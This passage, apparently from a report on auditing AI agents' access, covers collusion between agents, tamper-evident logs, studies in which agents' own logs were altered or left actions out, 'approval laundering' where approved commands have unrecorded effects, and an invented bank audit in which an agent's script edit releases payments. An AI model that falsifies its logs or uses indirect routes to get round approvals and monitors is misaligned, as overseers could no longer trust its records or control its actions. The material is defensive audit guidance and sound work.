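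The collusion test then looks for pairs of agents in any of these situations:

- **Combined authority:** one agent can approve the other's access and can also influence it.
- **Manipulated decision:** one agent can influence the agent that approves its access.
- **Crossed boundary:** one agent can influence the other, and their combined reach covers two areas that the company has decided to keep apart.

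Influence may pass through other agents along the way. Collusion here doesn't require any intention, since an attacker could steer both agents.

One pair of agents in the example shows how a decision can be manipulated. The first agent, seeking access to a restricted release, puts evidence in a review queue. The second reads the queue and decides whether to grant access. The link from the first agent to the second has a strength of 0.21875, just enough to stay on the map. Each agent is within a separate limit of 0.5 on how far apart the permissions in its own reach may be. Reviewing each agent alone would reveal no problem, but the pair fails because the first agent can influence the decision about its own access.

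Parisel doesn't claim that a link proves data has moved, that one agent can command another or that the whole chain would work in practice. The model leaves out timing and conditional approvals, and it depends on people describing the company's resources and rules correctly. Parisel illustrates it with ten invented agents and hasn't tested it in a working company, so it's unknown how many of its warnings would be useful.

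The distance also measures separation within the company, not harm. Reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero because both concern the same resource. Suppose the invoice agent could influence a second agent that approves payments, and both had permissions only within Finance. The strength of the link would be at most 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625. This is below Parisel's threshold, so the link would disappear from the map and the collusion test would miss the invoice agent's influence on payment approvals. A bank that uses the theory should therefore set a much lower threshold for links within Finance. It should also list the nightly job as if it were an agent, because the model covers only listed agents.

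## Keeping records that show what was allowed and what happened

A map of total reach shows what the invoice agent could affect. An auditor also needs records to answer six questions about what the agent actually affected and whether anyone had allowed it.

| Question | What to record | Which system should record it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The agent's own identity, and the version of its model, instructions and tools | The authorisation server, and the system that installs new versions |
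| For whom, and on what task? | The user and a task number | The authorisation server |
| With what access? | The credential's ID and its scope | The authorisation server |
| Who or what approved the action? | The approver or policy, the time and the exact action approved | The approval system |
| What did the agent do? | The operation, its arguments and the result, including refusals | The system that carried out the operation |
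| What followed? | Which programs used the result, and what they did with it | Those programs |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, proposes a similar minimum. It also includes any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access and its cause. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum covers the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient, so an entry could meet it by recording that the agent sent an email without showing to whom. An IETF working group issued its own version of the draft in September, which is still a work in progress.

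### Two log entries for one action

Suppose supplier 4471 redesigns its invoices. A manager approves a change to the matching script, and the agent makes it. A poor log entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T11:42:08Z",
  "account": "finance-automation",
  "action": "update file",
  "result": "success"
}
```

The auditor can conclude only that someone or something with access to the shared account changed a file. A useful entry for the same action contains much more:

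```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T11:42:08Z",
  "request_id": "r-70412",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "agent_version": "3.2",
  "user": "clerk-118",
  "task": "T-2093: new invoice layout, supplier 4471",
  "credential_id": "tok-58c1",
  "scope": "write matching-scripts/match_4471.py",
  "approval": {
    "id": "ap-377",
    "by": "manager-042",
    "time": "2026-11-12T11:39:51Z",
    "approved_file_hash": "b81e...04"
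  },
  "action": "update file",
  "file": "matching-scripts/match_4471.py",
  "hash_before": "60fd...9a",
  "hash_after": "b81e...04",
  "result": "success"
}
```

A hash is a fingerprint of a file's contents. The approved hash matches the hash after the change, so the agent saved exactly the version that the manager had seen. The agent's version number, 3.2, should lead to a saved copy of its model settings, instructions and tool list. Without that copy, the auditor can't tell what version 3.2 was.

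When the nightly job runs, it should write its own entry with the script's hash and the number of each payment it approves, because nobody can record at 11:42 what the script will do that night. The auditor can then search for the hash "b81e...04" and find every payment that depended on the agent's change.

No single system has all this information. The repository should record the file, the authorisation server the credential, and the approval system the manager. Each record should include the request ID, so that the auditor can join the records and check whether they agree.

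### Naming both the agent and the user

The repository can record the agent and the clerk only if the request identifies both. In OAuth, the token can do this:

```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-118",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "client_id": "finance-agents",
  "aud": "urn:bank:script-repository",
  "scope": "scripts.write",
  "jti": "tok-58c1"
}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) is the clerk who gave the authority, and "act" (actor) is the agent using it. "client_id" is the program's registration with the authorisation server, and "jti" is the token's ID. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) introduced the actor field. It also allows impersonation, in which the token names only the clerk.

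Kasselman and colleagues instead identify the agent by its client ID, which works if each agent has its own registration. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that the client ID fails to identify the agent when one registration covers several agents, as "finance-agents" does here, or when a request passes through other services. The bank should use the actor field or register each agent separately.

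Token exchange can also record a chain of agents, but a draft from the IETF (2026) notes that the standard has no agreed way to preserve and check the chain over several exchanges, so the bank has to test that its own server keeps earlier agents' names. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software in a multi-agent system responsible for keeping the records consistent.

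Few organisations seem to have solved this. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the software company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

A correctly signed token proves that the holder of a key granted some access, but not that the clerk understood or wanted a particular action. A click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window is weaker evidence. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent emails a document to a journalist. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation, but the authorisation server has no matching grant. If the firm's policy requires a grant and the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy even if the user approved it. If the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, the auditor can conclude only that the firm failed to keep the record, not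 that there was no grant.

### Protecting the log from changes

Many agents keep their log in an ordinary file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a malicious tool can overwrite such a file. The paper recommends storage that accepts only new entries or makes any alteration visible.

A hash chain makes alterations visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system that runs on a separate machine from the agent, computes a hash for each row of its log:

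row hash = SHA-256(previous row's hash, row number, row's contents)

SHA-256 is a standard function for computing hashes. If someone edits row 50, its hash no longer matches its contents. If they recompute that hash, row 51 no longer matches, because it includes row 50's hash, and the same happens with every later row. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the bank also has to regularly send the latest one somewhere the log's administrators can't alter it. An auditor can then check the chain against that copy.

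### Why the agent should not write its own log

A hash chain can show that nobody changed an entry after it was written, but the entry may have been false or incomplete from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with aider, a coding agent, by altering the application around the model so that it left the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The application kept a hash chain over its own log, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

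The researchers had also set up a second log outside the application. It recorded all traffic between the application and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They compared the two logs, looking for events missing from the agent's log and for entries in it with no matching event. This exposed all 28 false logs.

In a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting any logs and used a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Reading the agent's log alone worked much worse. A panel of people recognised 37% of a separate set of altered logs. One AI model recognised 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the genuine logs as altered.

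Logs can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the application rejected the reply and asked again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left tool calls out of the log in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

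The tests covered five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes and assumed that whoever ran the second log was honest. An organisation could rewrite both logs. The model's provider may hold a third copy, and in one set of runs its stored copies matched the second log for all 708 model calls.

The cyber security agencies' advice to prevent agents from writing to the logs therefore makes sense. The application can still keep notes for debugging, but an auditor should treat them as the agent's own account. The bank already has better sources, because the repository, the order database and the payment service can each log what they receive. It should send those logs to storage that neither the agent nor the team that runs it can change.

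Shared accounts make even independent logs weaker evidence. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail server's log shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor needs another record to tell which.

### When an approved command does more than the record shows

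A record can also be accurate and unaltered but omit much of what an approval led to. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that ask for approval before running a command. It uses the term "approval laundering" for cases in which the record correctly names the approved command but omits some of its effects.

In one example from Vite, a tool for building websites, an agent asked to install the project's dependencies. The approval record contained the exact command and showed that it would start a process. After the approval, the package manager also ran the project's post-install script, and the installation wrote files, but the record didn't show any file changes.

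Nothing malicious happened, and an experienced developer would expect an installation to write files. But an attacker who can change the project's script, or a package it uses, can make the same approved command do other things.

Knowing what a command generally does isn't always enough to understand a record of its use. In another example, an agent called a documentation tool through MCP. The record showed the call but not that the tool would contact a remote server. Only the project's 123-byte settings file showed that.

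The researchers sort effects into six classes: running a process, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container and using an MCP tool. Their condition for an adequate approval record is:

effects of the run ⊆ effects in the record

The record must include every effect the approved command could have, given the files, tools and settings in place at the time of the decision. It may also include effects that never occur. One run with an unrecorded effect is enough to prove a record inadequate, but no single run can prove it adequate, because another run might behave differently.

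Software that decides from an inadequate record will sometimes be wrong. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a policy allows installations that only run processes, but requires a second approval for any that also change files.
2. Two installations have identical records, but only one of them changes files.
3. A rule that sees only the record has the same information both times, so it must allow both installations with the same probability, p.
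4. To be certain of the right decision, it needs p = 1 for the harmless installation and p = 0 for the other. No value of p satisfies both.

Choosing at random reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Refusing both installations is safe but blocks legitimate work. The proof doesn't apply if the record contains something that distinguishes the two cases, so the remedy is to add that information before the decision.

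### How many effects the records missed

Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. They checked how many gaps would close if the software also used general knowledge of the type of command, and then the project's own scripts and settings.

| Runs | Number | Missed an effect: record alone | With knowledge of the command type | With scripts and settings too |
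|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests built for the study | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Control runs on shared tests in five coding agents | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

The overall figure of 40 in 111 depends on the mix of tests, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. The researchers included control runs to check that differences between the agents' approval screens didn't create false gaps, and they chose the public projects because they contained scripts or settings that trigger further actions. The results still show that the gap occurs in real projects and that information available before the decision can often close it.

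Zhang and colleagues therefore propose an effect-bound record, which works as follows:

1. Before the decision, software reads the project's scripts and settings and predicts the command's effects.
2. The record stores the command and the predicted effects, with the files behind each prediction and their hashes.
3. The approval system adds its decision.
4. After the run, software adds evidence of the actual effects but can't change the prediction.

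An auditor can then compare what the approval covered with what happened.

The researchers tested the predictions on 18 projects that they hadn't used to develop the software, and finalized every prediction before running anything. One project failed during setup. In the other 17, records based on the command alone missed 10 effects, while the effect-bound records missed three, all of them file changes. The effect-bound predictions were exactly right for 13 of the 17 projects, compared with nine for predictions based on the command alone.

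The drawback was a large number of extra approvals. The test policy required one whenever the scripts or settings suggested further effects or produced a warning, which happened in 17 of the 18 projects. In nine of the 17 projects that ran, the command caused no kinds of effect beyond those in the simpler record. Requiring approval this often would soon cause approval fatigue. But the record and the policy are separate, so the bank could store every prediction and require a person's approval only for, say, changes to payment scripts.

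Six classes are too coarse for that policy, though. "File" covers both a temporary note and the script that controls payments, and "network" covers both downloading a package and sending patient records to a stranger. A record can meet the coverage condition and still omit the detail that matters, so the bank would have to add the file, the destination and the type of data. Zhang and colleagues allow for such refinements but didn't test them. They tried the record in Claude Code's approval system with only one request, which the system denied without involving a person, so it's unknown whether people make better decisions when they see the predicted effects.

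The coverage condition also applies only until the approved command and everything it started have finished. If the agent saves a matching script at noon, the condition doesn't cover the payments that the nightly job later makes using that script. The bank can use its map of indirect reach to identify those payments and add "tonight's payment run will use this script" to the manager's approval record.

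### Keeping health and client data out of the wrong hands

A complete log of a hospital agent's activity could hold patients' test results, nurses' questions and the agent's draft letters in one place. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log is a valuable target. An investigator who is allowed to check the agent's permissions doesn't necessarily have a right to read every patient's results.

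For most questions about access, the log doesn't need the data itself. The hospital can record that the agent read the haemoglobin and potassium fields in version 12 of a patient's record, without copying the values. An auditor who is allowed to see the values can open that version. Zhao recommends that an independent log contain only the fields needed to answer the question it was created for. Kasselman and colleagues advise recording a token's ID or hash instead of the full token, which a thief could use.

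Some investigations need the contents, because an access log can show that the agent opened the right patient's record but not that it then put another patient's diagnosis in the letter. The hospital could keep the contents in a separate encrypted store and record each time someone opens an item. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts contents by default and can disclose one event at a time, so an auditor could examine three disputed letters without seeing the rest.

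Deleting old contents doesn't have to break the log's hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each row's hash depends on a fingerprint of the contents, not on the encrypted contents, so the hospital can erase the contents after the retention period and still prove that the event took place and what the system decided. It also has to erase any copies in its backups.

However, a plain fingerprint may not hide a short value. If patient numbers have nine digits, someone can hash all one billion possibilities and look for a match. The hospital can prevent this by using HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use, and storing the key separately from the log.

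The Singapore Consensus advises developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Logged reasoning could help find faults, but it may repeat much of a patient's record and may not show why the agent acted. The hospital could keep the reasoning for a few weeks in the encrypted store, and keep the access log for as long as its legal duties require. It should keep the contents of outgoing letters longer than the reasoning, because it can't take back a letter and a patient may not complain about one for months.

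## Writing the audit requirements and testing them

Good records help an auditor only if the auditor has a clear requirement to compare them with. Suppose the bank's policy on the invoice agent states, "Access is limited to the project folder." An auditor can open the folder's settings, find the agent's account there and record a pass. But the policy doesn't cover links that lead out of the folder, keys stored in its files or the nightly job that runs the agent's scripts.

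For an agent that only checks invoices, the bank could write this instead:

> During a task, the agent can read the named supplier's invoices and purchase orders and save notes in one folder. Every other request fails, and the system that refuses it logs it. No program with wider access runs the notes or reads settings from them.

The auditor can try to break each of these sentences. If the agent's credential opens another supplier's order, the bank has failed.

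Some published controls are closer to the bank's first version. The Secure Controls Framework's control *AI Agent Action Authentication & Authorization* (2026) requires that "mechanisms exist" to check each agent's actions and map them to "authenticated user or system identities". A bank that runs five agents under one service account could argue that it complies, because the account is a system identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* phrases some audit steps as questions that a manager can answer with just "yes", such as whether the customer reviews and enforces its policies through audits.

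| Weak wording | How a poor control could pass | Wording an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| "Agents use authenticated identities" | Five agents share one account | "Each agent has an identity that no person or other agent uses" |
| "Access is reviewed regularly" | A manager signs a list of folder permissions once a year | "By the fifth of each month, the owner removes every permission that no current type of task needs" |
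| "High-risk changes need approval" | A manager approves a script, but the job also runs scripts that nobody approved | "The job runs a script only if its hash matches a version that a named employee approved" |
| "Access can be revoked promptly" | The bank cancels a token, but the agent's session continues | "Within 15 minutes of an order, every system refuses the agent's requests" |

### Eight model requirements

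The requirements below are a proposal, not the text of any law or standard. Their time limits suit an agent that could move money or change patient records.

| Requirement | Model wording | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | "The organisation lists every agent it runs, with a named owner and all its credentials. No unlisted agent holds a working credential." | The list, account records and bills from model providers | Search accounts, tokens and network traffic for agents missing from the list |
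| 2. Identity | "Each agent has an identity that no person or other agent uses. Every request names the agent and the user or owner it acts for." | Tokens and the receiving systems' logs | Trace a sample of actions to one agent and one person |
| 3. Need | "For each type of task, the owner records every permission, the step that needs it and any alternative the owner rejected." | The dated record | Remove a permission in a test system and see whether the task still succeeds |
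| 4. Expiry | "A credential lasts at most 10 minutes. The server renews it only while the task is open." | Server settings and issue logs | Close a task, then try to use and renew its credential |
| 5. Delegation | "A second agent receives no permission that the first one lacks or that its part of the task does not need. It inherits every ban." | Both agents' tokens | Use the second agent's token for an action that only its usual role allows |
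| 6. Reach | "The owner keeps a current map of everything the agent can read, change or cause by any route. The owner closes or justifies each route that the task does not need." | The map, the settings behind it and the owner's reasons | Recompute the map, then try one route |
| 7. Records | "Systems that the agent cannot alter record each action, refusal and approval, with the agent, user, task and access." | Logs from the receiving systems | Perform known actions and look for them in the logs |
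| 8. Revocation | "Within 15 minutes of an order, every system refuses the agent and any agent working for it. The organisation tests this every quarter." | Dated test results | Revoke access during a job and time the last accepted request |

Requirement 6 needs its second sentence because, without it, the bank could accurately map the route from the scripts to the payment account, leave it open and still pass.

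An auditor should start with the inventory, because an agent missing from it would not be checked against the other seven requirements. Michael Scott, head of security at the software company Immuta, gives a sensible order for the next checks in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He would first ask which identity an agent uses and whether that identity belongs to the agent alone, then what the agent can access, why, and whether the access ends when the work does.

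### Stricter limits for agents that could do more harm

Applying all eight requirements in full to every agent would waste effort on harmless ones. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, sorts controls for agents into three levels. Organisations can't waive the most critical controls, may adapt the standard ones sensibly, and can treat the rest as best practice.

A bank could similarly set each agent's limits according to the worst effect that agent could cause by any route. The figures here are also proposals.

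| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect | A change to the team's own work that someone can undo within a day | Disclosure of confidential data inside the organisation, or a change that is costly to undo | A payment, harm to a patient, disclosure to outsiders, permanent deletion or a change to access rights |
| Longest credential | 8 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Time to cut off access | 1 working day | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
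| New reach map | Every year | Every quarter | Every day, by software |
| Who tests the controls | The owner | Internal audit, every year | Someone independent of the owner, every quarter |

In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, submitted *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The submission suggests measures that could help to place an agent, including the types of financial action it can start, the value and speed of its transactions, the sensitivity of the records it can open, and the time needed to detect and reverse an error. AIUC counts the transactions within an agent's authority, but the bank should count those within the agent's total reach, including payments that the nightly job makes.

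The invoice agent's own permissions put it in the medium column, because it reads confidential orders and edits scripts. Its total reach includes the payment account, which puts it in the high column. If the bank lets the nightly job run only approved scripts and stops copying the invoice folder to the supplier portal, the agent drops back to medium. Owners can therefore reduce their audit work by closing such routes. If the bank classified agents by nominal scope instead, an owner could get a lighter audit by moving a dangerous permission from the agent to a job the agent controls.

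### Three routes to adoption

The quickest route is to add tests under criteria that auditors already use. AC-6 and the SOC 2 criteria both address least privilege, so the bank's auditor could now test what the invoice agent can access, without a new rule. The SOC 2 criteria are also open to change through a public consultation, which began in October (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*) and runs until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

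Banks also use independent model validation, in which outsiders check the models used for risk and compliance. The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents* describes one such review of agents that check customers for money laundering and sanctions. The accounting firm Kaufman Rossin examined the agents' accuracy, the traceability of their decisions, change control and monitoring. The article doesn't mention any test of credentials or access, so a bank that relies on model validation would have to ask for one. Each auditor also devises different tests, which makes two clean reports hard to compare.

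An overlay would give everyone the same text. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarise more than 80 comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST in March. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should add agent-specific overlays or profiles to existing frameworks rather than build a separate framework. But NIST had only proposed its agent overlays when it last updated the project page on 20 October.

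Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that a voluntary NIST standard may become binding in practice, because courts could treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and federal buyers and insurers could require it. If the standard prescribes one design for agent identity, the firm that sells that design gains a lasting advantage. That is a reason to write requirements as results, such as "every system refuses the agent within 15 minutes", without naming a product or token format.

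A separate agent standard makes the most sense for companies that sell the same agent to many customers, since one certificate could replace part of each customer's questionnaire. The bank built its own agent, so it would do better to add the tests to its existing audits now and move them into an overlay once NIST publishes one.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 demand

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes it as covering policies, governance structures and management processes across the organisation. Independent certification bodies assess organisations against it, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (Zeltser) notes that the standard targets the management system, not the behaviour of agents. A certificate might show that the bank has a process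 for managing AI risks, but it is weak evidence that the invoice agent holds the right permissions.

AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, applies to particular agents. Its July 2026 text is much more specific about access. Requirement A003 calls for limiting an agent's data access based on the task, the user's role, the agent's role and the context. B006 covers actions beyond the agent's authorised privileges, and D003 covers unauthorised tool calls. Under D004, outside experts must test the tool calls at least every three months. For each requirement, AIUC-1 separates what a company "should" do from what it "may" do, and several of the model requirements appear only under "may".

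| Model requirement | AIUC-1, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inventory | A named person approves changes to the AI system; no list of all the company's agents |
| Identity | A unique identity for each agent is optional |
| Need | Limits depend on task, role and context; no recorded reason for each permission |
| Expiry | Companies should avoid persistent data access; permissions for single subtasks are optional |
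| Delegation | Stopping agents from silently inheriting elevated permissions is optional |
| Reach | No map of indirect reach |
| Records | Companies should log activity; full chains of delegation and protection against tampering are optional |
| Revocation | No timed test |

The missing revocation test would be easy to add, since AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that firms test whether staff can pause an agent or revoke its access. The omission of indirect reach is more serious. The quarterly tool-call tests check for actions outside the agent's scope, but editing a matching script is within the invoice agent's scope. A tester could see the agent edit one and record a pass without learning what the nightly job does with the script.

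According to Sigman, of the audit firm Schellman, AIUC looks for gaps at a company seeking the certificate, helps close them and runs adversarial tests. An auditor then examines the evidence. Most organisations need four to eight weeks. Sensiba (2026), another audit firm, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that AIUC's tests include thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC issues the certificate, and testing continues every quarter (Schellman, 2026).

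This combination gives a buyer evidence that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide. But Zeltser points out that the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data flows to include. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Its founders reply that AIUC would lose money if it insured bad agents. That incentive is real, but it applies only to losses that the policies pay for. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement.

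The AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 criteria, has partnered with AIUC on a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The accounting firm KPMG has obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that interviews its staff. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate was evidence of rigour but didn't eliminate risks.

A bank that buys a certified agent should ask which version, tools and data flows the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly results. The seller's certificate can't cover the bank's own programs, so the bank still has to trace what the agent can reach through them.

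### When one test is enough

Auditors often test an automated control only once in a period. If software refuses a payment above the limit today, it will refuse the same payment tomorrow unless somebody changes the software. The auditor can therefore test one refusal and then check that the company controls such changes.

This works for a database that compares the supplier in a token with the supplier in an order, but not for a language model that determines which permissions a task needs, because its output may change when a clerk rewords the task or even when the wording stays the same. Noyan's classifier granted unnecessary permissions on 23% of tasks, so a test of one random task would have missed the problem about three times in four.

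If the bank lets a model predict each task's permissions but uses fixed software to enforce an upper limit on them, the auditor can test the limit once and sample the predictions.

Even the single test depends on the bank recognising what counts as a change. AIUC's list includes new model versions, instructions, data sources, tools, credentials, memory and approval thresholds. A provider may update a model without the bank doing anything, so the bank should lock the model version where it can. It should also add changes to the programs on the reach map to the list. If an administrator gives the nightly job access to payroll, the invoice agent's reach grows even though the agent itself hasn't changed. AIUC recommends retesting only the affected parts, provided the company can show that the change did not affect the rest.

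For the model's decisions, the auditor needs a large enough sample. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, a random sample of n decisions contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Decisions tested | Errors found | Highest compatible error rate |
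|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 25 | 1 | 17.6% |
| 59 | 0 | Just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |

The calculation for the rows with one error is the same, except that it adds the probability of finding exactly one error. A sample of 25 with no errors can't support a claim that the model is right 95% of the time, because a model with a 5% error rate would produce such a sample 28% of the time.

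These figures are valid only if the auditor picks decisions at random from the whole period. Twenty-five decisions from one session may all share the same cause, so the auditor learns much less from them than from 25 decisions made on different days. If the bank changed its model in June, the auditor needs a separate sample for each version. A sample of ordinary work measures only the model's error rate on such work. An attacker will look for the cases where the model errs and can try again after each failure, so even a 1% error rate may be too high for access to payments.

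### Three active tests

An auditor who only reads logs depends on somebody having already tried the forbidden action. It is better to try it.

The auditor should test the limit with a request that should fail, such as using the invoice agent's credential to ask for another supplier's order. This request should go directly to the database, not through the agent. If the agent declined, the auditor would learn something about the model but not whether the database enforces the limit. The auditor should also send a request that ought to succeed, because an expired credential would fail every time and make the limit appear to work. Scott similarly suggests that buyers ask the vendor to show an authorised agent requesting data it doesn't need, to see whether the product blocks the request or only reports it afterwards.

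Someone other than the control's designer should write these cases. Zabolotnii tested checks on a coding agent's file changes. After some adjustment, the checks stopped all 87 forbidden changes in the designer's own collection. A model from another company then wrote 79 more without seeing the checks, and 35 got through. Of the 62 that the checks were meant to catch, they missed 16. Every case was constructed for the test, so the results don't give a failure rate for real work, but they show that a perfect score on the designer's own tests can be misleading.

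The test cases should also include forbidden requests that look legitimate. In the same study, a simpler check was based only on the file path that the agent declared. It let through 62 of the 87 forbidden changes, including all 12 that used a link to leave the permitted area.

The auditor recomputes the reach map from the scheduler's job list, the accounts' permissions, the workflow triggers and the sync settings, because starting from the owner's map would repeat the owner's omissions. Any resource that appears only on the auditor's map is a failure of requirement 6. The auditor then checks that a test system has the same settings as the real one and makes a harmless change there to confirm at least one route.

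**A timed revocation.** The auditor starts a job that sends a request to each system every few seconds, including requests from a second agent. Someone then gives the order to cut off access, and the auditor notes when each system last accepts a request. The longest possible delay is:

delay = time to act on the order + longest credential life that a system accepts without checking for cancellation

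If staff need four minutes to act and the order database accepts a 10-minute token until it expires, the delay can reach 14 minutes. With a 60-minute token, no procedure could guarantee the 15-minute limit. The auditor should give the order to revoke access just after the agent receives a new token, because testing with a token that is about to expire would understate the maximum delay.

### An audit that passes on permissions and fails on reach

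Suppose an auditor examines the invoice agent for the nine months to 30 September 2026. The audit is invented, like the bank.

The entitlement review finds no problems. The agent has permission to read invoices, save notes in the invoice folder, read purchase orders and change matching scripts. The owner has recorded why the work needs each permission, and a manager has carried out all nine monthly reviews on time. The auditor picks 59 actions at random and traces each to the agent, a clerk and an open task. The auditor then tries the agent's credential on the ledger and on payroll, and is denied access to both. Many audits would stop here and report that the bank applies least privilege.

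The auditor then recomputes the reach map. The owner's map has three resources: the folder, the scripts and the purchase orders. The auditor's map has seven, including the payment account, because the auditor also traces access through the nightly job and the sync program. The bank's policy requires a manager to approve every script change, but the nightly job runs any script it finds, whether or not a manager approved it.

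To confirm the route, the auditor works in a test copy of the bank's systems:

1. At 14:30, the auditor uses the agent's credential to change a script so that it approves a $1 payment to an invented supplier with no purchase order.
2. At 15:00, the auditor orders the agent's access cut off. Every system refuses the agent by 15:11, within the limit.
3. At 23:00, the nightly job runs the changed script and approves the payment. The test payment service pays the dollar.

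The bank revoked the agent's credentials within the time limit, but a change the agent had already made still released money eight hours later. The bank's emergency procedure therefore has to include finding and reversing such changes.

To grade the finding, the auditor considers the worst effect, how easily someone could cause it, and what else would catch it. The payment service can pay up to $400,000 a night. A clerk compares payments with purchase orders every Friday, so a false script could release seven nights' payments, or $2.8 million, before anyone noticed. An outsider might start the attack with an instruction hidden in an invoice. The auditor grades the finding as high, and the 59 clean actions don't lower the grade. They show that nobody misused the route in those cases, but the fault is in the design of the job.

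If the bank is listed, its financial auditor must also decide whether this is a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the bank's controls would fail to prevent or detect a material error in time. The answer depends on the bank's size and how reliable the Friday check is.

| Part of the finding | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Requirement | 6: the owner closes or justifies each route that the task does not need |
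| Fault | The nightly job runs scripts that nobody has approved, so the agent can cause payments |
| Cause | The owner mapped the agent's own permissions and left out the job |
| Possible loss | $2.8 million before the Friday check |
| Grade | High |
| Repair today | Remove the agent's permission to change scripts |
| Repair within 30 days | Make the job refuse any script whose hash is missing from an approved list that the agent can't change |
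| Retest | Repeat the $1 script, then hide the same change in other code that the script loads. The job must refuse both |

The bank also has to find out whether anyone used the route. If the job recorded the hash of each script, the auditor can compare the hashes from all 273 nights with those of the approved versions. Even a full match wouldn't change the grade, because the route was open on all those nights.

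Once the retest succeeds, the bank can restore the agent's permission to change scripts. The agent can now reach four resources instead of seven. The supplier portal is still one of them, so the agent stays in the high column until the bank stops the sync or moves the agent's notes.

### Cost, box-ticking and access that changes by the hour

Small firms could object that they can't afford any of this. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that compliance costs fall harder on them. In the comments to NIST, only ACT, an association of app developers, raised the matter directly. It warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small developers.

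Grading by total reach answers part of this objection. A clinic whose only agent drafts replies from a public price list needs just a one-line inventory and a short yearly check. Automation also helps, because once someone has written a refusal test, running it 299 times takes little more work than running it once. But an agent that pays suppliers can do as much damage to a three-person firm's accounts as to a large firm's, and the small firm may have nobody independent to approve scripts or test controls. Its cheapest option is usually to remove the agent's ability to make payments. If it won't do that, it should expect to pay for an outside test.

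Another objection is that firms will produce the paperwork and change nothing. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) gives some grounds for this worry. In a survey of 261 compliance professionals and ACA clients, 81% agreed that their oversight of AI matched the risk, but only 51% were confident they could document it at short notice. Only 38% of firms had a formal programme to test or validate AI outputs. The sample may not represent the industry, and the questions covered all uses of AI, not just agents. Still, many firms seem more confident in their oversight than their testing justifies.

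Active tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork, since no document can make the ledger reject a payment. But if the auditor sends the same five forbidden requests every year, the bank will make sure that those five fail. The auditor should write new cases each time and keep them private until the test. Auditors would still have a reason to be less thorough, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. Banks and hospitals can reduce this pressure by having someone outside the agent's team appoint the auditor, and by publishing the audit's scope along with its result.

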